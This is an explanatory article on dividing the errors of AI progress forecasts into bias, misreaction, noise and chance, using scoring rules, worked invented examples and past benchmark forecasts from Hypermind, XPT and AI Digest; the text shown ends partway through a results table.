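# Breaking down errors in past AI progress forecasts into bias, overreaction and noise

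## AI forecasts and how their errors are scored

A forecast of AI progress predicts what AI systems will be able to do, or how widely people will adopt them, and when. It usually includes a number. Typical forecasts predict the best score any system will reach on a mathematics test by the end of next year, or the year a robot will be able to fold laundry. AI researchers, amateurs and professional forecasters have made many thousands of these predictions. Many have now come due, so anyone can compare them with what happened.

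That comparison shows how large the errors are but not what caused them, which we need to know to improve the next forecast. An error may combine bias (a consistent error in one direction), misreaction (adjusting too much or too little to evidence), noise (variation unrelated to the outcome) and chance (events nobody could have foreseen). No published study appears to have divided the errors of AI forecasts into all four parts at once. The evidence comes from separate tests of individual parts, on different forecasts by different people.

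### Guessing when lunch will arrive

Suppose five colleagues order lunch from the same restaurant every working day, and each writes down how many minutes they expect the courier to take. An app shows them the weather and the number of orders ahead of theirs. After some months, they review their notes.

The food took ten minutes longer than the five people guessed, on average across all of them and all the days. This average error is the bias, and adding ten minutes to every guess removes it, even if nobody finds out what caused it.

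They also notice that everyone adds twenty minutes when it rains, although rain slows the courier by only five. The colleagues are right to treat rain as evidence of a delay, but they overreact to it. If they had added only one minute, they would have underreacted. Misreaction means either error. Shifting every estimate by the same amount cannot correct it, because the error changes with the weather. The rain adjustment itself has to be a quarter as large.

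On one dry Tuesday, all five look at the same screen, but one guesses 25 minutes and another guesses 45. Nothing about the courier explains the gap, and the person who guessed 45 might have guessed 35 an hour earlier. This kind of variation is noise. Averaging the five guesses removes much of it, because guesses that are too high and too low partly cancel.

Then the courier gets a puncture. Nothing on the screen pointed to it, so the extra delay is chance, and no adjustment to the guesses will help. Better evidence might help, because with a live map of the courier's position, the colleagues could have foreseen some delays that the old screen didn't reveal.

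### Who makes the forecasts

Four kinds of record supply most of the material on AI, and they differ in which of these parts they can bring to light.

The first is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The respondents are researchers with recent papers at leading AI conferences and journals. For the 2023 edition, the organisers wrote to about 20,000 people and 15% took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

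The survey's core is a list of tasks (39 in 2023), ranging from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. Each respondent estimates when AI will be able to do four of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes how the organisers combine the answers into one forecast per task. Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance that AI can do the task to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance that AI will be able to do it within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The organisers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, then average the curves of the roughly 250 people who answered for that task. The date people usually quote is the year the average curve crosses 50%.

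ESPAI's questions barely change between editions, but its respondents do, because the organisers contact recently published researchers each time. A shift in the forecasts between editions therefore combines changes of mind with changes in who answered. The organisers also expanded from two publication venues to six in 2023, though Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the old and new venues held similar opinions. ESPAI is useful for studying bias and disagreement, but not for tracking how individuals respond to news.

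Metaculus is a public website where thousands of volunteers make forecasts, which they can update as often as they like while a question is open. Binary questions call for a probability, and continuous questions call for a distribution over dates or quantities. The site combines these forecasts into the Community Prediction, a median that takes their timing into account. A second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, gives more weight to people with good records and then makes the result more extreme, on the theory that crowds are too cautious. AI questions cover lab funding, export bans and legislation as well as what AI systems can do, so a score for "AI questions" only partly measures forecasts of AI progress. The crowd also varies from question to question. In one analysis by Metaculus staff, 2,052 users had made 10,497 forecasts on 64 binary AI questions, or about five per user across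 the whole set.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) only once, from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI and other fields. A superforecaster is a person whom organisers have picked out for a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. The tournament's main subject was the risk of catastrophe up to 2100, but it included shorter-term questions about AI test scores. Participants forecast alone at first and then in teams, where they tried to persuade one another. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its forecasts show only what participants thought at that time.

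The same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to survey the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and the institute plans to continue it through 2028. This design is in principle the best of the four for studying misreaction, because a researcher can compare one person's forecasts before and after a piece of news. But most waves have covered a new subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth wave, the only one in which the organisers collected updates on a question from the first.

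### Benchmarks, and how a question resolves

Many of the forecasts that people can already score concern benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of problems with a rule for marking the answers, which lets researchers compare AI systems on one scale. For example, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) consists of difficult programming problems, and LEAP panellists predicted the highest accuracy any system would reach on it by given years.

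Benchmarks give clear numbers, but those numbers can mislead. The problems in LiveCodeBench Pro change over time, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* warns that a score on one quarter's set may not carry over to later ones. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks also often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems get nearly everything right. Because scores are capped at 100%, someone who predicts 95% can underestimate the result by at most five points, however fast AI is progressing. Sarma and colleagues also list the leaking of test problems into training data among the documented defects of benchmarks, and such leaks can raise a system's score without a matching gain in ability.

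A question resolves when someone determines its answer under rules the organisers wrote in advance. On Metaculus, each question has an open date, a close date after which nobody can forecast, and a resolve date. The rules usually name a source for the answer. The prediction-market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* reproduces the wording of a LEAP question about the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI. The source named there is a future edition of a St. Louis Fed study. If that edition can't be used, a panel of experts appointed by the institute will choose a similar study.

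A forecaster can foresee an event almost exactly and get no credit for it because of a small difference in the question's wording. In the ninth LEAP wave, panellists estimated when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this did not count because the models were already out.

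Forecasts for ESPAI's tasks are even harder to settle. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in under a year, whether or not any lab chooses to. Nobody publishes a list of what labs could have done, so scorers have to judge each task themselves and may disagree.

Sometimes it is unclear even what kind of quantity is being forecast. LEAP's organisers asked panellists what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that the world looked most like a slow, moderate or rapid scenario of AI progress. An answer of 30% is a forecast of a vote share, and it doesn't show how confident the panellist is in that share. The organisers at first reported such answers as probabilities, but they changed the wording after readers objected. The difference affects scoring because a vote-share forecast is compared with the actual vote share, while a probability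 is compared with whether the event happened.

### From error to score

The error of a forecast is the outcome minus the forecast. If a forecaster expects a top benchmark score of 60% and the best system reaches 75%, the error is +15 points. A positive error means AI progressed faster than the forecaster expected, and a positive average over many questions means the forecasts systematically underestimated progress.

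For dates, the error is the forecast minus the outcome, instead of the outcome minus the forecast, so that a positive error still means AI progressed faster than expected. If a forecaster expects a milestone in 2030 and it arrives in 2026, the error is +4 years. The subtraction is also reversed for any quantity that falls as AI improves, such as the cost of running a model, and for yes-or-no questions on which "yes" would mean slow progress. If an analyst forgets to reverse it on some of the questions, real bias will cancel out in the average.

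The squared error is the error multiplied by itself, so a miss of 15 points gives 225. Squaring removes the sign, which means the flip has no effect. It also makes large misses count heavily, with one miss of 20 points weighing as much as four misses of 10. The mean squared error is the average over many forecasts, and it divides into bias, misreaction, noise and chance.

For yes-or-no questions, the same measure is called the Brier score. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33 on average.

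A forecaster can have a Brier score well above zero without having made a mistake. If she is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% probability will happen, and her average score on those questions will be 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. That is only slightly better than the 0.25 she would get by always answering 50%. Yet if the available evidence really supported nothing firmer than 70%, all of that 0.21 is due to chance. Metaculus staff defended the site's record with a similar argument. One reader objected to their talk of an event's "true probability", because with enough information even a coin toss has a probability of 0 or 1. The staff replied that one must then decide what information people could reasonably have obtained. The objection is sound, so how much of an error counts as chance depends on what information the analyst assumes forecasters could have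 obtained.

Two other scores apply to forecasts that give a whole probability distribution. The log score is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecaster placed on what actually happened. The rest of the distribution doesn't affect it, and it can be arbitrarily bad if the forecaster thought the outcome very unlikely. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole distribution by averaging the Brier scores of every question of the form "will the outcome be at or below x?" Under all three scores, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

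Scores also depend on when forecasts are made. In their analysis, Metaculus staff averaged the score over the life of a question, so a forecast that stands for two days counts twice as much as one that stands for a single day. This average mixes early forecasts with late ones made when the answer was almost clear. It is hardly comparable with a score for XPT participants, who could not revise their forecasts after October 2022.

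### The same score with opposite remedies

Suppose two groups each forecast four benchmark results. The first group's forecasts are each 10 points too low, an error of +10. The second group's errors are +10, −10, +10 and −10. Both groups have a mean squared error of 100. Raising every forecast by 10 points reduces the first group's mean squared error to zero. The same correction changes the second group's errors to 0, −20, 0 and −20, which doubles its mean squared error to 200.

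Misreaction can produce an even sharper conflict. Suppose each new piece of evidence warrants moving a forecast by 10 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. One group moves by 15 and another by 5, so both are 5 points off, with a squared error of 25. Cutting all moves by a third eliminates the error of the group that overreacts. But the group that underreacts needed to double its moves, so the cut leaves it almost 7 points off and raises its squared error to about 44.

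The scatter in the group with errors of +10, −10, +10 and −10 could be noise, which averaging in more forecasters would reduce, or chance, which nothing would reduce. The four errors look the same in either case, so an analyst needs more than one forecast of the same outcome, from different people or from one person at different times, to distinguish noise from chance.

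## Splitting squared error into bias, misreaction, noise and chance

Measuring bias, misreaction, noise and chance separately requires a formula with a term for each. For inflation surveys, Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, divided each forecaster's mean squared error into a constant bias, a bias that varies with the news, noise, and an irreducible remainder. A simpler version works for AI benchmarks, with a single term for how people respond to evidence instead of one for every kind of economic news.

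### Deriving the formula

Suppose people forecast the top score on many benchmarks, in percentage points. The outcome on any one benchmark is

x = m + r + u

Here m is the average outcome over all the benchmarks. For each benchmark, r is how far above or below m the evidence available at the time suggested the outcome would be. A benchmark on which scores were already climbing steeply might have an r of +20. The term u is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted from that evidence, such as the effect of an unexpected new training method. Both r and u average zero over the benchmarks.

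The forecast is

f = m − B + (1 + θ)r + e

B is the bias. It has a minus sign because a positive bias means forecasts are too low. θ (theta) measures misreaction. When θ is zero, the forecaster moves as far as the evidence warrants. A positive θ means overreaction, and a negative θ means underreaction. If the evidence warrants a move of 10 points, she moves 15 at θ = 0.5 and 6 at θ = −0.4. At θ = −1 she ignores the evidence, so her forecasts differ between benchmarks only because of the noise, e, which also averages zero.

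Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives the error:

x − f = B − θr + u − e

Squaring it produces four squares and six cross products, such as −2θru. If r, u and e average zero and are uncorrelated with one another, all six products average out to zero over many questions, which leaves

mean squared error = B² + θ²var(r) + var(e) + var(u)

where var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In order, the four terms are bias, misreaction, noise and chance.

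The assumption that r, u and e are uncorrelated follows mostly from their definitions. If u were correlated with r, the evidence would help to predict u, and the predictable part would belong in r. If the noise, e, were correlated with r, the correlated part would be a response to evidence, which θ covers. The noise can't be correlated with u either, because nothing that existed when the forecast was made predicts u.

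Using a single θ is a bigger simplification. Suppose half the variance of r comes from published test scores, to which forecasters overreact by 40%, and half from news about computing budgets, to which they underreact by 40%. Their average θ is zero, so an analyst who fits one θ will find no misreaction and count the error from both as noise.

### An invented example

Take an average outcome of 60 points and an average forecast of 50, so B is 10. Let r have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 15 points, and let forecasters underreact with θ = −0.4. Noise has a standard deviation of 8 and chance a standard deviation of 12. All these numbers are invented. They give

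10² + (−0.4)² × 15² + 8² + 12² = 100 + 36 + 64 + 144 = 344

The typical miss is the square root of 344, or about 18.5 points. Chance contributes 144, or 42% of the squared error, so even a flawless forecaster would typically miss by 12 points. These forecasters leave 40% of the evidence unused, but misreaction contributes only a tenth of the squared error because squaring 0.4 gives 0.16. If they left 80% unused, misreaction would contribute as much as chance.

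Juodis and Kučinskas applied their formula to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks economists every quarter about the US economy. For inflation in the current quarter, constant bias and misreaction to news together made up 37% of an individual forecaster's mean squared error, noise 33% and irreducible error 30%. For inflation a year ahead, the shares were 53%, 17% and 30%. The smaller share of noise at the longer horizon is partly an artefact of their statistical procedure, which selected a more flexible model there and so left less variation to count as noise.

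### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

An analyst who has only a list of forecasts and outcomes can't observe r, u or e. The usual test in that position comes from Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. It fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from the forecast:

x = α + βf + residual

For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the intercept α is 0 and the slope β is 1, so the forecast itself is the best prediction of the outcome. A slope above 1 means the forecaster should have predicted larger differences between benchmarks, and a slope below 1 means the predicted differences were too large. Mincer and Zarnowitz call forecasts efficient when the slope is 1, which happens when the errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts.

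The slope equals the covariance of outcome and forecast divided by the variance of the forecast. In the invented example, outcomes and forecasts share only r, so their covariance is (1 + θ)var(r) = 0.6 × 225 = 135. The variance of the forecasts is 0.36 × 225 + 64 = 145. The slope is therefore 135/145, or about 0.93.

The forecasts look almost efficient by this test, even though the forecasters underreact badly and add a lot of noise. Underreaction alone would produce a slope of 1.67, and noise alone would produce a slope of 0.78, so the two effects nearly cancel. They would cancel exactly if the noise had a variance of 54 instead of 64.

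A forecast can pass Mincer and Zarnowitz's test for bias and efficiency without being optimal. In their terms, an optimal forecast misses only by the random shock that makes events "ultimately unpredictable", while an unbiased, efficient forecast can miss by more.

A slope below 1 is also ambiguous. In the example, noise alone produces a slope of 0.78, but so would 28% overreaction with no noise. The noise adds 64 to the squared error, while the overreaction would add only 18.

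All of this assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2026), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, model a forecaster whose readers act on his forecast, as a central bank does when it sets interest rates after seeing its staff's inflation forecast. If he is unsure how strongly they will react, the forecast with the lowest mean squared error can be biased and have a slope other than 1. They offer this as one possible reason why the slope for the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts fell from near 1 around 1990 to below zero by the mid-2000s. Forecasts of AI progress could also influence the outcome if they changed investment or regulation. A survey's median forecast for one benchmark seems less likely to change the score.

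### Averaging 25 forecasters

Suppose 25 people forecast the same benchmarks, all with the bias and underreaction of the example but with independent noise. Averaging their forecasts divides the noise variance by 25, from 64 to 2.56. This lowers the mean squared error from 344 to 282.6 and leaves the other three parts unchanged.

The slope changes much more, rising from 0.93 to 1.62, because the covariance is still 135 but the variance of the averaged forecasts is only 81 + 2.56 = 83.56. The noise in each person's forecasts had masked the underreaction. Sung (2021) argues in *Macroeconomic Expectations and Cognitive Noise* that noise explains a similar contradiction in economic surveys, where people seem to revise their own forecasts too much while the average forecast moves too little.

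Real forecasters share some of their noise. A misleading headline, for example, can push everyone's forecast the same way, and averaging won't remove that shared error. If 16 of the 64 units of noise variance were common to all 25 people, the average would keep those 16 plus a twenty-fifth of the other 48, or about 18. The slope would then be 1.36, and the underreaction would look milder than it is.

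People also differ in their biases, so averaging their forecasts can reduce bias as well as noise. In the inflation survey, averaging cut the mean squared error for the current quarter from 3.53 to 1.17. Juodis and Kučinskas attribute 20% to 60% of the gain to lower noise, depending on how far ahead people were forecasting, and the rest to biases that partly cancelled. One person's bias is therefore a poor guide to the bias of a survey's average forecast.

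### Theil's split

The econometrician Henri Theil pioneered a way of dividing squared error that needs only forecasts and outcomes. In the form that Mincer and Zarnowitz used, it is

mean squared error = (average error)² + (1 − β)²var(f) + (1 − R²)var(x)

where R is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. The three terms correspond to a correction in two steps. Adding the average error to every forecast removes the mean component. Stretching or shrinking the forecasts around their average until the slope is 1 removes the slope component. The residual component is what remains after both steps.

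For the single forecaster in the example, the mean component is 100, the slope component is 0.7 and the residual is 243.3. The mean component equals the squared bias, but the slope component isn't the misreaction. Misreaction and noise together add 100 to the squared error, and 99.3 of that is in the residual, along with 144 from chance. For the average of 25 people, the slope component is 31.7, close to the true misreaction of 36.

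| Invented example | One forecaster | Average of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Four-part formula** | | |
| Bias | 100 | 100 |
| Misreaction | 36 | 36 |
| Noise | 64 | 2.6 |
| Chance | 144 | 144 |
| **Theil's split** | | |
| Mean component | 100 | 100 |
| Slope component | 0.7 | 31.7 |
| Residual component | 243.3 | 150.9 |
| **Mean squared error** | 344 | 282.6 |

Asking more questions wouldn't solve this problem. Another forecaster could have the same bias but react perfectly to the evidence, have a noise variance of only 10, and work on benchmarks where chance contributes 234. Her mean squared error would also be 344. Her forecasts and outcomes would have the same averages, variances and correlation as in the original example, so all three of Theil's terms would be identical. The difference would appear only if 25 people like her forecast the same benchmarks, because the slope for their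 average would be almost exactly 1 instead of 1.62.

This makes it hard to conclude much from the slope components that Mincer and Zarnowitz found when they divided the errors in several sets of American business forecasts for 1953 to 1963. In one set of forecasts of gross national product, the mean component was 39% of the squared error, the slope component 5% and the residual 55%. In another set of forecasts of the same quantity, the slope component was 55%. Overall, they judged the slope component rather negligible and the residual by far the largest. Forecasters who reacted correctly to the evidence would produce a small slope component, but so would forecasters whose underreaction and noise cancelled out. Each set also covered at most 11 years, so sampling error could have moved the shares a lot.

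Some software uses an older version of Theil's split, which replaces the slope component with the squared difference between the standard deviations of forecasts and outcomes. The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients* compares this version with the regression version on an invented series that alternates between −1 and +1, where a forecaster predicts 0 in nine periods out of ten. The older version attributes 96% of the squared error to forecasts that vary too little, while the regression version attributes 9% to the slope and 91% to the residual.

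The economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold preferred the regression version because even the best possible forecasts vary less than the outcomes. In the benchmark example, an ideal forecaster predicts m + r. Her forecasts have a standard deviation of 15, while the outcomes, which also contain u, have a standard deviation of 19.2. The older version would count this difference as a flaw in her forecasts.

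Forecasts can vary far less than outcomes when outcomes are nearly unpredictable. In *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) had AI systems forecast hourly returns for 1,000 American stocks, and the forecasts were almost flat. Forecasts of trading volume for the same stocks varied much more. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the flatness to how little of the variation in returns is predictable. So people who forecast nearly the same score for every benchmark may be underreacting to the evidence, or may have little evidence to go on.

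### Murphy's split of the Brier score

For yes-or-no questions, the standard method comes from meteorology. In 1973 Allan Murphy divided the Brier score into three terms, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, an analyst groups the forecasts by stated probability. Reliability is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all the forecasts. Despite the name, lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share of events that happened. It measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, so higher is better, and it is unrelated to the resolution of a question. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by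 one minus that share, and is the same for everyone who forecasts the same questions.

Suppose someone forecasts 100 AI milestones, where "yes" always means faster progress. The numbers are again invented. She gives 50 of the milestones a probability of 20%, and 15 happen. She gives the other 50 a probability of 60%, and 40 happen. So 30% of the first group happen, 80% of the second, and 55% of all 100.

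- Reliability is half of (0.30 − 0.20)² plus half of (0.80 − 0.60)², which is 0.025.
- Resolution is half of (0.30 − 0.55)² plus half of (0.80 − 0.55)², which is 0.0625.
- Uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.45, which is 0.2475.

Her Brier score is 0.025 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.21. Replacing her 20% forecasts with 30% and her 60% forecasts with 80% would reduce the reliability term to zero and improve the score to 0.185.

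The reliability term includes her bias. Her forecasts averaged 40%, but 55% of the events happened, so her squared bias is 0.15² = 0.0225. The remaining 0.0025 is Theil's slope component. The share of events that happened rose by 50 percentage points between her two groups, while her average forecast rose by 40, a slope of 1.25. This suggests underreaction, though noise could have hidden some of the underreaction, as with benchmark scores.

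Uncertainty minus resolution, here 0.185, matches Theil's residual. It contains chance, most or all of the noise, and any misreaction hidden by noise. Less noise would raise the resolution, since forecasts would follow the evidence more closely. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) extends Murphy's approach to forecasts of quantities, using the Mincer–Zarnowitz line to recalibrate them. In the benchmark example, its counterpart of resolution rises from 125.7 for one forecaster to 218.1 for the average of 25, out of a maximum of 225, the whole variance of r.

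Better-calibrated forecasts are therefore not always more accurate. Dimitriadis and Puke compare two models that forecast how much a stock-index future will fluctuate from day to day. The model with data on trading within each day had the lower average error, 1.78 against 2.52 on a score suited to such forecasts, but it failed a calibration test that the other model passed. Its miscalibration added only 0.03 to its error, far less than the reduction it achieved by distinguishing calm days from turbulent ones. They also compare professional forecasters of US inflation with ordinary consumers. Both groups were about equally well calibrated, but the professionals were significantly better at telling high inflation from low.

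Murphy's split becomes unreliable when a record contains few forecasts or many different probabilities. If every forecast is a different number, each group has one member, and its share of events is either 0% or 100%. Recalibrating to those shares would turn every forecast into the correct answer, so the entire Brier score would look like poor calibration. Analysts usually merge nearby probabilities into wider groups, but then the three terms don't add up exactly to the original score. Siegert avoids this by calculating each term as a difference between average scores, with and without recalibration, though the analyst still has to choose how to recalibrate. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* adds that a calculation from a sample overstates how much recalibration would help, because the analyst fits the correction and scores it on the same outcomes.

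### The data each part needs

Estimating bias requires only forecasts and outcomes, but for many questions. In the benchmark example, individual errors have a standard deviation of about 15.6 points. The average over ten questions has a standard error of 4.9 points, so a true bias of 10 points would be barely distinguishable from zero. With 40 questions, the standard error falls to 2.5 points. Both standard errors assume that chance affects each question independently. A shared shock, such as faster progress on everything, would move all the errors together and look like bias.

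When many forecasters answer the same questions, researchers can measure noise without knowing the outcomes. They need the same people to answer repeatedly, because a gap between two people on one question may come from noise or from different readings of the evidence. Juodis and Kučinskas kept only forecasters who had answered at least 20 times, and only survey rounds with at least 20 of those forecasters. They then estimated how each person usually responded to the movements all the forecasters shared, and counted the rest as noise.

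Adding a second forecaster is enough to recover all four parts correctly in the example, if the two share the same θ and have independent noise. The covariance between their forecasts is then (1 + θ)²var(r) = 81. Dividing this by 135, the covariance between forecast and outcome, gives 1 + θ = 0.6, so the variance of r is 135/0.6 = 225. The noise is the variance of the forecasts minus the covariance between them, 145 − 81 = 64. Chance is the variance of the outcomes minus that of r, 369 − 225 = 144.

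The method gives wrong results if the two people share some of their noise. If they share 16 of the 64 units, the same calculation gives 15 for misreaction, 48 for noise and 181 for chance. The parts still add up to 344, so the analyst can't tell from the total that the split is wrong. The BIN (bias, information and noise) model splits errors in probability forecasts in a related way, and it also depends on statistical assumptions.

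Averaging more forecasters also reduces the number of questions an analyst needs. An analyst would need roughly 1,400 independent questions to distinguish a single forecaster's slope of 0.93 from 1 with reasonable confidence, but only about 20 to distinguish the slope of 1.62 for the average of 25 forecasters from 1.

Misreaction is easiest to identify when the same person forecasts the same quantity before and after a piece of news. Comparing these revisions with outcomes shows whether the person moved too far or not far enough. *Measuring Under- and Overreaction in Expectation Formation* (Kučinskas and Peters, 2024) uses this idea to trace how forecast errors respond to economic news over time. For AI, Metaculus and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel can supply such revisions.

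Analysts cannot measure chance directly, so they estimate it by subtracting the other three parts from the total squared error. The estimate therefore depends on which evidence they considered. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, distinguish forecasts that make full use of some of the available evidence from forecasts that make full use of all of it. An analyst can test only for the weaker property, by checking whether particular pieces of evidence predict the errors. Suppose someone later finds a published figure that every forecaster overlooked and that would have predicted 44 of the example's 144 units of chance. Those 44 units should have been counted as misreaction, with θ = −1 for that piece of evidence, leaving 100 units of chance.

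## Bias in forecasts of benchmark scores

Since 2021, four projects have collected enough forecasts and outcomes to show whether forecasts of benchmark scores tend to be too high or too low. The typical forecast has usually been too low, although people overestimated scores on a few benchmarks. The size of the error depends heavily on who was forecasting.

### Hypermind's forecasters in 2021 and 2022

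In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of every year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to how accurate their probabilities are, and each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH consists of problems from American high-school mathematics contests, and solvers have to produce their own answers. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on it, according to a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, so random guessing scores about 25%.

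When Hypermind's forecasting contest opened, the best systems scored 6.9% on MATH and 44% on MMLU. The forecasters expected scores of 12.7% and 57.1% for June 2022. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports outcomes of 50.3% and 68%, which were 37.6 and 10.9 points higher than forecast. Both results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions, and the forecasters had thought even 20% on MATH extremely unlikely.

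Forecasts for the other two benchmarks, which tested computer vision, missed by less. Scores for recognising actions in videos rose somewhat faster than forecast, while scores for classifying images altered to fool the system rose somewhat more slowly.

Some of the failure on MATH and MMLU may have come from Hypermind's interface, which limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant, later estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if he had been free to widen it. He thought the MATH result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid a second group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast made with a tool that had no such limit. The June 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

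Luck also made the first year's error larger, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. A one-day delay would have made the MATH forecasts look far better, but it would have changed only the size of that error. The forecasters had expected a score just above 50% in 2025, a prediction that Steinhardt had found surprisingly bold.

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. He reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had expected slightly too much on MATH and too little on MMLU. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same date were a little more bullish and, by his reckoning, did slightly better.

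Hypermind's forecasters had until mid-August, which gave them an extra month of news and time to read Steinhardt's published predictions. They did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. Steinhardt had already said that their 72.5% median for MMLU looked too low, because he calculated that combining two existing techniques would give 74.2%. Some of the evidence for a higher forecast was therefore public, so it is hard to attribute the whole miss to chance. One participant suspected that the site's display of current scores led ill-informed forecasters to predict lower scores. Another reader wondered whether the aggregate still included forecasts that nobody had updated.

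Sarma and colleagues cite Steinhardt's comparison in arguing that near-term accuracy should help decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. Two benchmarks in one year provide little evidence for that decision. Sarma and colleagues also propose frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, which would provide more evidence.

### The probabilities in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

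XPT participants made their forecasts during the same summer and autumn but had to look further ahead, to 2024 for MATH and MMLU. They also forecast scores on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages, and the year an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

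| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These figures are probabilities rather than errors in points, so an analyst can't use them to calculate a mean squared error, but can still use them to detect bias. Suppose each figure is the probability the group gave to progress being at least as fast as it was. Actual progress should exceed a calibrated forecaster's median half the time and her 90th percentile a tenth of the time. Over many questions, her figures would therefore spread evenly between 0% and 100% and average 50%.

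If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 24.6% or less about 4% of the time, and 9.7% or less about 0.1% of the time. The true odds are less extreme because the questions are related. Two test mathematics, and better language models help with all four. Even so, the superforecasters' figures are hard to explain without bias.

Their forecasts were off partly because they were slow to take in news. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although a system called Minerva had just scored 50%. They raised the forecast in the second stage. Steinhardt thinks that some of them may have run out of time in the first stage, and that the AI experts may have done better partly because they had heard of Minerva sooner.

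The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. A general reluctance to believe in new technology would have made these forecasts too pessimistic, so the bias on AI needs an explanation specific to AI, or at least to benchmarks. The superforecasters' weakness was also specific, since their accuracy across all 38 resolved questions was nearly identical to that of the experts.

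### AI Digest's survey for 2025

The forecasters in the next project had the opposite general outlook. AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, recruited 421 people through social media and its newsletter to forecast developments in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results, found that 73% had some professional or academic experience with AI. Half of the forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

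They forecast five benchmarks. The result on RE-Bench, which consists of open-ended machine learning problems, was almost exactly what the median respondent expected: 1.13 against a forecast of 1.1, on a scale where 1 is a baseline set by human experts. The other four have percentage scores:

- SWE-Bench Verified has 500 software problems taken from real projects.
- Cybench has tasks from professional hacking competitions.
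- OSWorld has simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document.
- FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −0.55 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20.0 | +1.03 |
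| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +0.03 |

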